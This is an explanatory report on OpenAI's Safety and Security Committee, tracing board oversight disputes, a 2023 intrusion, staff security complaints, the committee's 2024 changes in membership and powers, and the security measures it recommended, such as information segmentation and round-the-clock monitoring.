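# OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its 2024 security recommendations

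## Before May 2024: OpenAI's board and its security problems

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is part of the board of directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controls the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI formed it in May 2024 to advise the board. In September 2024, OpenAI turned it into an oversight committee with no company managers on it and published its recommendations, which included tighter internal separation of information and more staff to watch the company's systems around the clock. How far such a committee can oversee an AI developer's security depends on what its members can find out, what they can order and what they have to disclose. Well before the committee existed, OpenAI's directors had complained that they were not kept informed. The company had also already kept one break-in from the public.

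### The nonprofit and the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, so they created a for-profit business that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

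The nonprofit's board controlled the business. Investors and employees signed agreements that put OpenAI's charter ahead of their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the nonprofit owned a company called OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit. The arrangement lasted until the restructuring of October 2025.

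On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. In OpenAI's (2023) statement, the directors wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered them in their duties. Four directors remained: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Almost all of the staff, including Sutskever, signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and OpenAI took him back on November 21. Of the four directors, only D'Angelo kept a seat. OpenAI announced that Bret Taylor would become chair, Larry Summers would join, and Microsoft, its main partner, would get a non-voting observer.

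The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety or security. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman, the chief executive, then rejoined the board that supervised him, along with three new outside directors, bringing it to seven members. The board also set up additional committees and an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors.

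### Managing security and overseeing it

A company's executives run its security program. They hire the security staff, decide who can access which systems, and respond to break-ins. Directors oversee the executives by hearing briefings, asking questions, approving or refusing large decisions and, as a last resort, replacing the chief executive.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained this division to a jury in May 2026 as a paid expert for Elon Musk in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that a nonprofit's board does not manage the organization but makes sure that its officers and employees are fulfilling the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* applies the same division to security. The government wrote the voluntary code for directors, not for the people who manage cyber security day to day. The trade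 association techUK lists the code's five headings in *Government publishes Cyber Governance Code of Practice*: risk management, strategy, people, incident planning and recovery, and "assurance and oversight". The code therefore treats planning for a break-in as part of directors' work, even though other people would do the repairs.

OpenAI (2024) said in a statement on May 21, 2024, that an internal staff group, the Safety Advisory Group, reviewed reports on what a new model could do and made recommendations before its release. Company leadership made the final decisions about model safety, and the board oversaw those decisions.

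The weakness of any such arrangement is that directors get most of their information about a company from the executives they are supposed to check. Several former OpenAI directors said at the 2026 trial that they had been told too little. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom for The Verge that Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and was not surprised because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, an earlier director called as a witness by Musk's side, testified that the whole board had objected to hearing nothing in advance. McCauley said that the nonprofit structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them.

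Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and put some of the conflict down to misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* recorded. Those claims concerned OpenAI's turn from charity to moneymaking, so the verdict does not settle who was right about the board. Toner and McCauley had also voted to dismiss Altman and had reason to defend that vote. Still, Toner and Zilis both said the directors learned of ChatGPT, OpenAI's most important product, only after its release. A board in that position would have had little chance of hearing about a weakness in the company's access controls.

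### What there is to protect, and from whom

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They hold nearly everything the training achieved, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) called them the "crown jewels" of an AI developer and compared the cost of producing them with the cost of using them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. A thief with the weights would need to know the model's basic design, which might be possible to infer from the weights, and would need computing power to run it, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief would also escape the restrictions and monitoring the developer applies to its customers.

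The weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage, so a company trying to protect them has some chance of noticing when someone moves them. Most people who work with a model also don't need unrestricted access to its weights, so the company can give them an interface that resists copying.

Research methods are harder to guard. They include the techniques and design knowledge that make one developer's models better than another's, and they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) counted 44 ways to steal such methods and noted that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough. Their main remedy is compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge up so that few people hold a complete method and each person sees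 only what their work requires. They expect the higher levels of protection to substantially restrict the ordinary ways researchers work together.

OpenAI also has to protect user data, especially people's conversations with ChatGPT. In July 2024 an engineer found that the ChatGPT app for Mac was storing these conversations as unencrypted text (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI issued a fix.

The threat may come from an outside intruder, such as a lone hacker or someone working for a foreign intelligence service, or from insiders, meaning employees, executives and contractors who already have legitimate access to the systems. According to RAND's newsletter, RAND's early advice was to reduce the number of people with access to model weights and to set up programs against insider threats. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it was investing in insider-threat safeguards and that it shared the weights of its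 unreleased and proprietary models only with Microsoft, according to VentureBeat.

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years and resigned in early 2024. In *Written Testimony*, Saunders (2024) told the US Senate that there were "long periods of time" when vulnerabilities would have let "hundreds of other engineers" bypass the access controls and steal OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. OpenAI said in its May 2024 statement that it restricted access to training environments and to its most valuable algorithmic secrets on a need-to-know basis. Both accounts can be true, since Saunders was describing the past and OpenAI the present. The testimony gives at least some idea of how many people effective access controls would have had to stop.

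Executives are insiders too, often with wide access. Security staff report to them, so the people who would have to refuse an executive's improper request may depend on that executive for their jobs. This is a problem even if no particular executive is under suspicion. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Altman's 2026 court testimony that OpenAI's founders did not think AGI "could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. Altman was talking about Musk, but the principle applies to any chief executive. Only the board can supervise the controls on executives' own access.

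### The intrusion of early 2023

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. The public learned of it in July 2024 from a New York Times article, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). According to two anonymous sources who knew about the incident, the hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technologies, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models, and so took no model weights.

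OpenAI's executives told the staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They saw no threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Some employees worried that if a hacker could get in, China could too.

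OpenAI has confirmed that its directors heard about this incident. The Times did not report what they asked or whether they agreed with the decision to keep it quiet. The executives' reasoning is open to question. A developer's methods can be very valuable to a competitor or a foreign state even if no customer data is taken with them. The belief that the hacker acted alone was the company's own judgment, and law enforcement had no chance to check it.

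### Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on the Superalignment team, a new group seeking ways to control AI systems smarter than people. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described an internal memo he had written in 2023 about OpenAI's security, which he considered "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He said he showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, most of whom called it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

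The company's leaders were very unhappy about that, Aschenbrenner said. The human resources department gave him a formal warning, and someone there told him that it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. He said the directors "apparently" pressed the leadership about security, which suggests that he heard this second-hand.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. The Information reported at the time that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, and that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner told Patel that his alleged leak was a brainstorming document on future safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing a sensitive reference. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning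 for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the warning he had already received for the security memo.

OpenAI disputes Aschenbrenner's account of why he was fired. It did not respond when the newsletter Transformer asked for comment in June 2024 for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that OpenAI appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". Bourgeois also said that the company disagreed with his descriptions of its security, particularly of the 2023 breach, and that it had dealt with the breach and told its directors about it before he joined. The statement, as the Times printed it, does not mention the warning.

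The Times wrote that Aschenbrenner sent his memo after the early-2023 breach and alluded to that breach on the podcast. But if OpenAI told its board about the breach before he arrived, it cannot be the incident he described on the podcast, which took place weeks after he wrote a memo as an employee. A footnote to Patel's transcript says only that an item it previously linked to was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. There were probably two incidents, and he did not identify the second. Otherwise, one of the accounts has the order of events wrong.

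Patel gave the company's side, that an employee who writes to directors is going outside the normal chain of command. But Patel also found this odd, because a board that has to make sure OpenAI follows its mission needs this kind of information. The second point seems stronger. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, a warning for writing to the board would discourage other employees from doing so, and the directors would then hear about security only from the people in charge of it. The whistleblower hotline of March 2024 gave staff another route, but it came too late for the memo.

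### The end of the Superalignment team

Aschenbrenner's team ended soon after he left. When OpenAI created the team, it publicly promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power. Lawfare observed that this was a large commitment for a business whose main expense is computing. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI decided not to keep the promise. Fortune (2024) listed Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, another safety researcher, among those who had also left by April 2024.

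In mid-May the team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within hours of each other. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quoted the posts in which Leike explained why. He wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Most of this was about research. Leike mentioned security and confidentiality only in a list of subjects that he thought deserved more of the company's attention, so his posts support Aschenbrenner's and Saunders's complaints but add no facts to them.

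Altman agreed with Leike that there was "a lot more to do" and promised to do it. OpenAI closed the team and moved its work into the other research groups, a change the company said had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). On May 21, in the same statement that described the board's oversight role, OpenAI acknowledged that its security would have to become strong enough to withstand attacks by sophisticated state actors. A week later, it announced the Safety and Security Committee.

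## 2024: from an advisory committee to an oversight committee

### The committee of May 28, 2024

OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024, and said in the same post that it had begun training its next frontier model. Four directors led the committee: Bret Taylor, who chaired both it and the board; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Altman. Five staff members joined them: the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the people in charge of security (Matt Knight), safety systems (Lilian Weng), preparedness (Aleksander Madry) and alignment science (John Schulman).

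The committee could make recommendations to the full board on "critical safety and security decisions", but it had no power to order a change or hold back a model. Its first task was to evaluate and further develop OpenAI's processes and safeguards over 90 days, ending August 26. The board would then review the recommendations, and OpenAI would publish an update on those it adopted, "in a manner that is consistent with safety and security". OpenAI did not promise to publish any that the board rejected. In September 2026, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) still described the committee as having this advisory role and asked Altman whether anyone had rejected its recommendations.

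An advisory committee can usually do little if the board ignores it, but this committee's four directors were a majority of the seven-member board that spring, so they could adopt any recommendation they agreed on. It was less certain that they would recommend anything uncomfortable, given who else was on the committee.

OpenAI also said it would consult outside experts, including two former government cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Neither was a committee member, and Joyce was already advising the company on security.

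### Managers reviewing their own work

Six of the nine members worked for the company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI forms safety and security committee to oversee AI projects* (2024) reported that some observers expected "little or no independent oversight" from a panel made up entirely of insiders. Calling the whole panel insiders is a slight overstatement, since Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman were not employees. That article and Morris's *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (2024) both described Altman as leading the committee, although OpenAI had named Taylor as chair.

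The criticism reflects a common worry in corporate governance, that managers will end up judging themselves. Knight ran OpenAI's security, so if the review found serious gaps there, he would be helping to write a criticism of his own work. Madry and Weng were in the same position on safety testing. This would matter even if all three were honest, because a manager who has chosen a set of access controls has already decided that the remaining risk is acceptable, and will probably think so again when asked.

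Altman had the most roles. As chief executive he was responsible for the company's budget and release schedule, as a committee member he would recommend changes to them, and as a director he would vote on those recommendations. The five staff members worked under him, so any who thought the company was moving too fast would have had to tell the directors in front of their boss.

There is still a good case for including managers on the committee. Outside directors see a company's systems mainly through presentations, so they can easily recommend something that is impossible or already in place. Knight could immediately say what a proposal would cost and which researchers it would slow down. Executives are also more likely to carry out recommendations they helped write. Membership also gave the head of security regular contact with directors. Aschenbrenner had lacked that contact when he sent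 his memo to the board and received a warning for it.

But managers can provide nearly all of this without being members. Directors can call them in, question them, and ask them to leave before making a decision. At listed US companies, for example, the finance chief presents the accounts to an audit committee made up only of independent directors. OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement in September.

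OpenAI announced the committee amid public criticism of its self-governance. Two days earlier, on May 26, former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had argued in The Economist that AI firms must not govern themselves. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reported that the two stood by their decision to dismiss Altman and regarded his return to the board and the departure of safety staff as bad signs for OpenAI's experiment in self-governance.

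Taylor and Larry Summers, another director, replied in the same magazine on May 30. According to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors* (2024), they pointed to the new committee and wrote that "the board is taking commensurate steps to ensure safety and security". They also wrote that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues".

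Taylor and Summers had first-hand experience of the company, but only from after Altman's return, when he had good reason to be open with a new board. Toner and McCauley were complaining about the years before that. The reply also put Taylor in an awkward position, because he was chairing a review of how Altman's company handled safety and security and had publicly vouched for Altman two days into it.

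### New members during the review

On June 13, OpenAI (2024) announced that Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, had joined the board and would sit on the committee. Nakasone had led both the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024), he was chosen for both posts in 2018 and retired in February 2024. In the announcement, OpenAI mentioned the need to secure its training supercomputers, model weights and customer data.

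Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, responded to the appointment by writing "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products" (Roytburg, 2024). People who fear government surveillance have reason to worry about a former NSA director on the board of a company that stores people's conversations. But the appointment made sense for protecting model weights against foreign states, because none of the other directors on the committee had a background in defending networks.

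The committee lost a member in early August when Schulman left OpenAI (Fortune, 2024). On August 8, OpenAI appointed Zico Kolter to the board and the committee (OpenAI, 2024). Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how AI models fail under attack. In 2023 his team showed that an automated method could find ways around the safeguards of large language models. He joined on the 72nd day of the 90-day review, so he could have played only a limited part in it. Within six weeks he was chairing the committee.

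### The senators' letter and OpenAI's reply

On July 22, while the review was under way, Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King sent Altman twelve questions covering the same subjects (U.S. Senate, 2024). They cited the New York Times article on the 2023 intrusion and asked how OpenAI prevented "malicious actors or foreign adversaries" from stealing a model, research or intellectual property. They also asked whether employees had raised concerns about the company's cybersecurity practices, and whether OpenAI planned to involve independent experts in its governance, "such as in its safety and security committee". The remaining questions covered government testing of new models, protection for whistleblowers, and the promise to spend 20 percent of computing power on safety research.

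Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31. According to NDTV (2024), he wrote that OpenAI would keep the 20 percent promise over several years. He also wrote that it would not enforce agreements that barred current and former employees from criticizing the company, unless both sides had agreed not to criticize each other. On oversight, he cited the Safety and Security Committee and its unfinished review. The senators had asked about independent experts, but the committee still included Altman and OpenAI staff. Kolter's appointment eight days later was closer to what the senators had in mind, though OpenAI did not connect it to the letter.

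Altman added on social media that the 20 percent applied to safety efforts "across the entire company". That made the promise much easier to meet, because all safety work would count, not only the kind the disbanded Superalignment team had done.

On August 8, the day OpenAI appointed Kolter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent a follow-up (Warren and Trahan, 2024). They quoted Kwon's reply, which mentioned the staff hotline of March 2024 and a "Deployment Safety Board" that would approve the release of models above a certain capability level. They asked how many hotline reports had reached the directors and requested a flowchart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto.

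They pointed to a specific failure, citing a Times report that a test version of Microsoft's Bing search engine in India had used GPT-4, then unreleased, in 2022 before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. The request for a flowchart was also reasonable because outsiders could not easily tell who had the final say on safety. By that August, OpenAI had publicly described roles in safety decisions for its Safety Advisory Group, its leadership, the Deployment Safety Board, the new committee and the full board.

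Warren and Trahan also asked about Altman's investments, which the Wall Street Journal had valued at $2.8 billion or more. The Journal had reported that Altman controlled 7.6 percent of Reddit and his stake gained $69 million when OpenAI announced a partnership with the site. He had also invested more than $1 million in the chip developer Rain AI, and OpenAI later signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of its chips. Warren and Trahan argued that such deals could strengthen his incentive to release products quickly. If they were right, Altman had a personal financial interest in the decisions the committee was reviewing, as well as a manager's interest in defending his own work.

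### The announcement of September 16, 2024

OpenAI published the results on September 16, three weeks after the 90 days ended and one day after a formal board consent on the committee. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI said the committee would become "an independent Board oversight committee" with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Time reported that Altman, Taylor and the staff experts left the committee.

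The change followed the committee's own recommendations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's safety committee to oversee security practices as an independent body* (2024). Altman therefore belonged to the group that recommended a committee without him. This is some evidence against the fear that managers would use their seats to protect themselves, though OpenAI has not published how the members reached the recommendation or whether anyone opposed it.

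OpenAI grouped the recommendations into five areas and said that it was adopting them:

- Independent governance, meaning the new committee.
- Security, with tighter internal separation of information, more staff for round-the-clock monitoring, and a possible center for AI companies to share information about threats.
- Transparency about safety work, where OpenAI pointed to the system cards it already published, which describe a model's capabilities and risks.
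- Collaboration with outside organizations, including independent testers, Los Alamos National Laboratory and the US and UK AI Safety Institutes.
- A single safety and security framework for developing and monitoring models, with defined criteria that a model must meet before launch.

The most definite recommendation was the new committee. Much of the rest described work already under way or things OpenAI would "explore" or "look for". OpenAI published its own summary, not the committee's report, so readers cannot tell which measures the members asked for and which the company had already planned.

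The committee's duties also grew. Company leadership would brief it on the safety evaluations of major models, and it would receive regular reports on models before and after release. It had already reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model. The committee would also approve the new framework and, "along with the full board", oversee model launches, with authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

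The power to delay a release was a real gain over the power to recommend. A delay protects the public from a model that might do harm in users' hands, but it does little to prevent theft. The weights are on OpenAI's servers from the time of training, and a thief can copy them whether or not the model has been released. OpenAI said the committee would also oversee security processes, but it described no power to order a security measure, such as cutting off an employee's access or moving a model to better-protected machines.

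| Date in 2024 | Outside directors on the committee | Company members | Committee's share of board seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Seligman | Altman and five staff members | 4 of 7 |
| August 8 | Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Seligman, Nakasone, Kolter | Altman and the staff experts | 6 of 9 |
| September 16 | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman | None | 4 of 9 |

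### How independent was the new committee?

OpenAI uses the word "independent" loosely. In the nonprofit's 2024 tax return, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, OpenAI wrote that it had formed "the independent Safety and Security Committee" in May of that year, when Altman and five of his employees were on it. The word could mean that the members do not work for the company, can act without the rest of the board, or do not depend on OpenAI for money. The September committee fit the first meaning well and the other two less well.

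#### Independence from management

No executive or employee remained on the committee. Its four members did not report to Altman and could now discuss his decisions without him or his staff present. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be addressing concerns about conflicts of interest with the change.

The committee still got its information from the people it oversaw. Company leadership briefed it on safety evaluations. OpenAI also promised "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams, which gave members a second source, but those employees worked for the same executives.

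The members had little help of their own to check what they were told. The nonprofit's tax return lists one employee in 2024 and about $7.8 million in spending, of which $7.6 million went to grants. The remaining $165,000 or so would not have paid for much of an outside security assessment, so the company would almost certainly have had to fund one. Even after managers were removed from the committee, it still depended on them for information, as the old board had.

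#### Independence from the rest of the board

All four members were also directors of OpenAI. Heise's *OpenAI founds independent body* objected that it was not entirely clear how a committee drawn from the board could be independent. That is a fair question about the word "independent", but board seats also strengthen the committee, because directors are legally responsible for the nonprofit and can vote to replace the chief executive. A panel of outside experts would be more detached, but OpenAI could ignore its advice more easily.

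The committee's power to act without the other directors depended on what OpenAI meant by "along with the full board". If the committee and the board could each delay a release, the committee's four members could stop a launch over the objections of the other five directors, who included Altman and Taylor. If the committee and the board had to act together, the four would have needed at least one more vote, assuming that a simple majority of the nine directors decided. Altman would then have kept a vote on the committee's most important decisions after leaving it.

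OpenAI did not say which of these it meant. Morris described the committee as having the authority to delay launches and did not mention the board. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Kolter testified that the committee had used its power to delay releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI was clearer about the safety framework, mentioning approval by the committee but not by the board. That would let the four members settle the launch criteria themselves.

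#### Independence from OpenAI's money

D'Angelo received nothing for his board work in 2023. In 2024 he received $140,000, according to tax data in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. Seligman received $127,500, Nakasone $99,030 and Kolter $53,494, each for part of the year. The nonprofit itself paid them nothing; the money came from related organizations, a category that includes the businesses the directors were supposed to oversee.

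Fees like these are normal for directors of a large company, and an unpaid committee might well do less work. The amounts are probably too small to sway people with successful careers elsewhere. It would still be cleaner for the nonprofit to pay its own directors, but its income in 2024 was only $691,271.

Two of the members also had business interests in AI. D'Angelo had his own AI startup, Poe, as Fortune (2023) noted when he kept his seat. Kolter was chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI security company, and Datadog's speaker biography, *Zico Kolter*, also lists him as a co-founder. OpenAI's decisions could help or hurt either business. Such interests are hard to avoid if a board wants members who understand AI, and they do not show that either man favored OpenAI.

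In its tax return, OpenAI counted eight of its nine directors as independent. The tax authority's definition allows reasonable fees for board work but excludes employees of the organization and people who have large dealings with it or its related companies. OpenAI also reported no business transactions between the nonprofit and its directors large enough to disclose. These answers are reassuring about the most obvious conflicts, but they come from OpenAI itself, on a return that Altman signed, and they don't cover smaller dealings.

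### Could anyone outside enforce it?

Toner and McCauley thought independent directors were not enough because the company's profit incentives were too strong. They had written in May that "without external oversight, this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable", and Time repeated the line when OpenAI announced the September changes. The company was then raising money at a valuation that could reach $150 billion, and investors paying that much expect it to release products.

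OpenAI responded that it also supported outside checks. Taylor and Summers had written that they favored effective regulation, and the September announcement included agreements with government institutes for research on AI risks and standards. But OpenAI had lobbied against a California bill that would have required developers to follow safety protocols, while more than 30 of its current and former employees supported the bill.

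On enforcement, Toner and McCauley were right about the committee as it stood in 2024. OpenAI alone had created it, chosen its members and rewritten its powers in less than four months, and no agreement with an outside authority prevented it from doing so again. Once such agreements existed, the main doubt was whether the committee would use its powers. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, in its summary of an interview about the 2025 restructuring, described the committee as having "real teeth" but perhaps not the will to use them.

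## The security recommendations of September 2024

OpenAI's announcement of September 16, 2024, has two short paragraphs on security. In the one sentence that lists what the company was doing, OpenAI wrote that it was pursuing "expanded internal information segmentation", more staff for its round-the-clock security operations teams, and "continued investment in ongoing initiatives" to protect its research and product infrastructure. It added that it was "carefully evaluating" the threat-sharing center, formally an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC).

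Large companies in other industries already use all four measures. How much protection the measures add depends on how a company carries them out and what security it already had.

### The starting point in June 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), posted on June 5, three months before the recommendations, describes the existing protections for the supercomputers that train its models. Staff requested access through an internal service called AccessManager. Access to storage that held model weights required approval from more than one person and expired after a set time unless renewed. OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest narrow permissions to employees who might otherwise have asked for broad ones, and people checked the suggestions. Programs in the research environment could connect only to internet addresses on an approved list. Internal and external teams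 simulated attacks, and an outside consultancy tested the defenses. OpenAI allowed exceptions when research required them, as long as other controls compensated. It deliberately withheld the details of how it detects intruders.

The post came out eight days into the committee's review. Committee member Matt Knight was one of its contributors, so at least one member knew exactly what was already in place. In the September announcement, OpenAI did not compare its plans with those existing measures. It mentioned "expanded" segmentation but did not say how much more there would be or where.

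### How information segmentation works

RAND recommends compartmentalizing research methods, and information segmentation applies the same approach to a company's data and systems in general. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that publishes a widely used catalogue of security controls, calls the underlying rule "least privilege". STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* reproduces NIST's instruction to allow only the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". The rule applies to software as well as people, because an intruder can exploit excess permissions in a program as well as an employee's carelessness.

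In practice a company goes through roughly these steps:

1. It classifies its assets by how much damage their theft would do. The weights of an unreleased model would rank near the top, and a list of office holidays near the bottom.
2. It defines groups, such as the people training one model or the people running one product, and decides which assets each group needs.
3. It grants access by need. A researcher who joins a project asks for its data, and someone responsible for that data approves or refuses.
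4. It logs use, recording who opened or copied what and when, so that security staff can notice a sudden change in someone's behavior.
5. It reviews the grants. People who change projects tend to keep their old permissions until someone removes them, so NIST's entry on this step, which *AC-6 Least Privilege* reproduces, tells organizations to check periodically whether each permission is still needed.
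6. It handles exceptions. If a training run fails at night and the only available engineer lacks access, the company needs a quick way to let that engineer in, with a record and an end date.

OpenAI's June post covers much of this list for model weights. AccessManager handled the third step, and grants that expire partly accomplish the fifth. Such systems often weaken at the sixth step, because temporary exceptions are easy to grant and nobody is in a hurry to revoke them.

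Research methods are harder to segment than weights because, as RAND puts it, they "resist centralization". To segment them, a company has to split up chat channels, documents and meetings. If OpenAI had done that before the intrusion of early 2023, the hacker would have learned less from the smaller forums, however the hacker got in. Researchers would also have learned less from each other, which is the main drawback of segmentation.

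#### A stolen account, a curious employee and an administrator

An intruder who steals a researcher's login can reach whatever that researcher can, which without segmentation might be every project in the company. Segmentation limits the intruder to one or two projects. To reach more, the intruder has to steal another account or request more access, and each attempt gives the security team a chance to notice. If the stolen account belongs to someone who works on the weights, segmentation does not help, and the company has to rely on other protections, such as the list of approved internet addresses, which makes it harder to send the weights anywhere.

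Segmentation works best against employees who are curious but have no plan to steal anything. When the system denies them access, they either give up or file a request that a colleague will see. Segmentation does much less to stop employees from misusing data that their jobs require. It also doesn't protect against people who can bypass the access controls, and William Saunders told the Senate that hundreds of engineers at OpenAI could at times have done so.

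Administrators are the hardest case because they run the systems that enforce everyone else's permissions. They can often give themselves access, and an administrator who also controls the logs can delete the evidence. NIST's guidance, as given in STIG Viewer, is that the staff who administer access controls should not also administer the audit functions. An administrator could still open a file without a good reason, but would need someone else's help to hide it.

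#### An invented example

Suppose a company has 1,000 staff and 20 projects, and everyone can access every project. With one permission per person per project, there are 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 permissions. If the company then limits each person to two projects, 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 permissions remain, a cut of 90 percent.

But 30 of the 1,000 are administrators who keep access to all 20 projects. The other 970 people have 970 × 2 = 1,940 permissions and the administrators have 30 × 20 = 600, for a total of 2,540.

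| Invented arrangement | Permissions | People who can reach an average project |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reaches all 20 projects | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Everyone reaches two projects | 2,000 | 100 |
| As above, but 30 administrators reach all 20 | 2,540 | 127 |

The administrators are 3 percent of the staff but hold almost a quarter of the permissions. A thief would need at least ten ordinary accounts to reach all 20 projects, but only one administrator account. Cutting the number of administrators from 30 to 10 would reduce the total number of permissions to 2,180, and would probably improve security more than moving a few hundred researchers from two projects to one.

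The count does not distinguish permission to read a project's meeting notes from permission to copy its weights, and it is accurate only if the controls work. Still, a director with no technical training could ask for these figures before and after a segmentation program and see whether anything had changed.

### What a security operations team does

A security operations team watches a company's systems for signs of intrusion or misuse and responds to them. MITRE, a US nonprofit that does security research for the government, lists such a team's tasks as monitoring, detecting, analyzing, responding and recovering in its guide *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022).

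At the start of a shift, the outgoing analysts explain which cases are still open. First-line analysts then answer calls and work through alerts as they arrive. An alert might concern a login from an unusual country or an account downloading far more than normal. The analyst looks for an innocent explanation, such as a business trip or a new project. If there isn't one, the case goes to more experienced colleagues, who follow it to the end. That can take hours or months, according to an earlier MITRE handbook, *Ten Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center*. In the meantime, the team may disable the account or disconnect the machine.

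Monitoring on nights and weekends matters because data can be stolen quickly. Copying a terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little more than two hours. An intruder who started at midnight could have several terabytes by the time the day shift arrived, and an analyst who discovered the transfer at nine in the morning would be too late to prevent the loss.

More people watching alerts will not catch every intruder, though. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that 85 percent of respondents from security teams around the world named alerts from security software on individual computers as their main reason for starting a response. Crowley also warned that sophisticated attackers work quietly and do not always set off alerts. To find them, skilled analysts have to search for traces without an alert to guide them, a practice known as threat hunting. OpenAI expected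 to need protection against such attackers, so it matters whether its additional staff were hired to hunt for threats or to monitor alerts.

#### How many people one post takes

A post is a single seat that someone must fill at all times. A week has 24 × 7 = 168 hours, so if each employee works 40 hours a week, one post takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people. If each employee also misses eight weeks a year for vacation, public holidays, illness and training, it takes 4.2 × 52 ÷ 44, or about five. UnderDefense (2026), a security company with an interest in making in-house teams look expensive, does the same calculation and gets five to six.

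The most common team size in Crowley's survey was ten. Ten people could keep two seats filled around the clock but would have no time left for other work, including threat hunting and maintaining their own tools. Crowley wrote that teams at large multinational companies can have hundreds of people.

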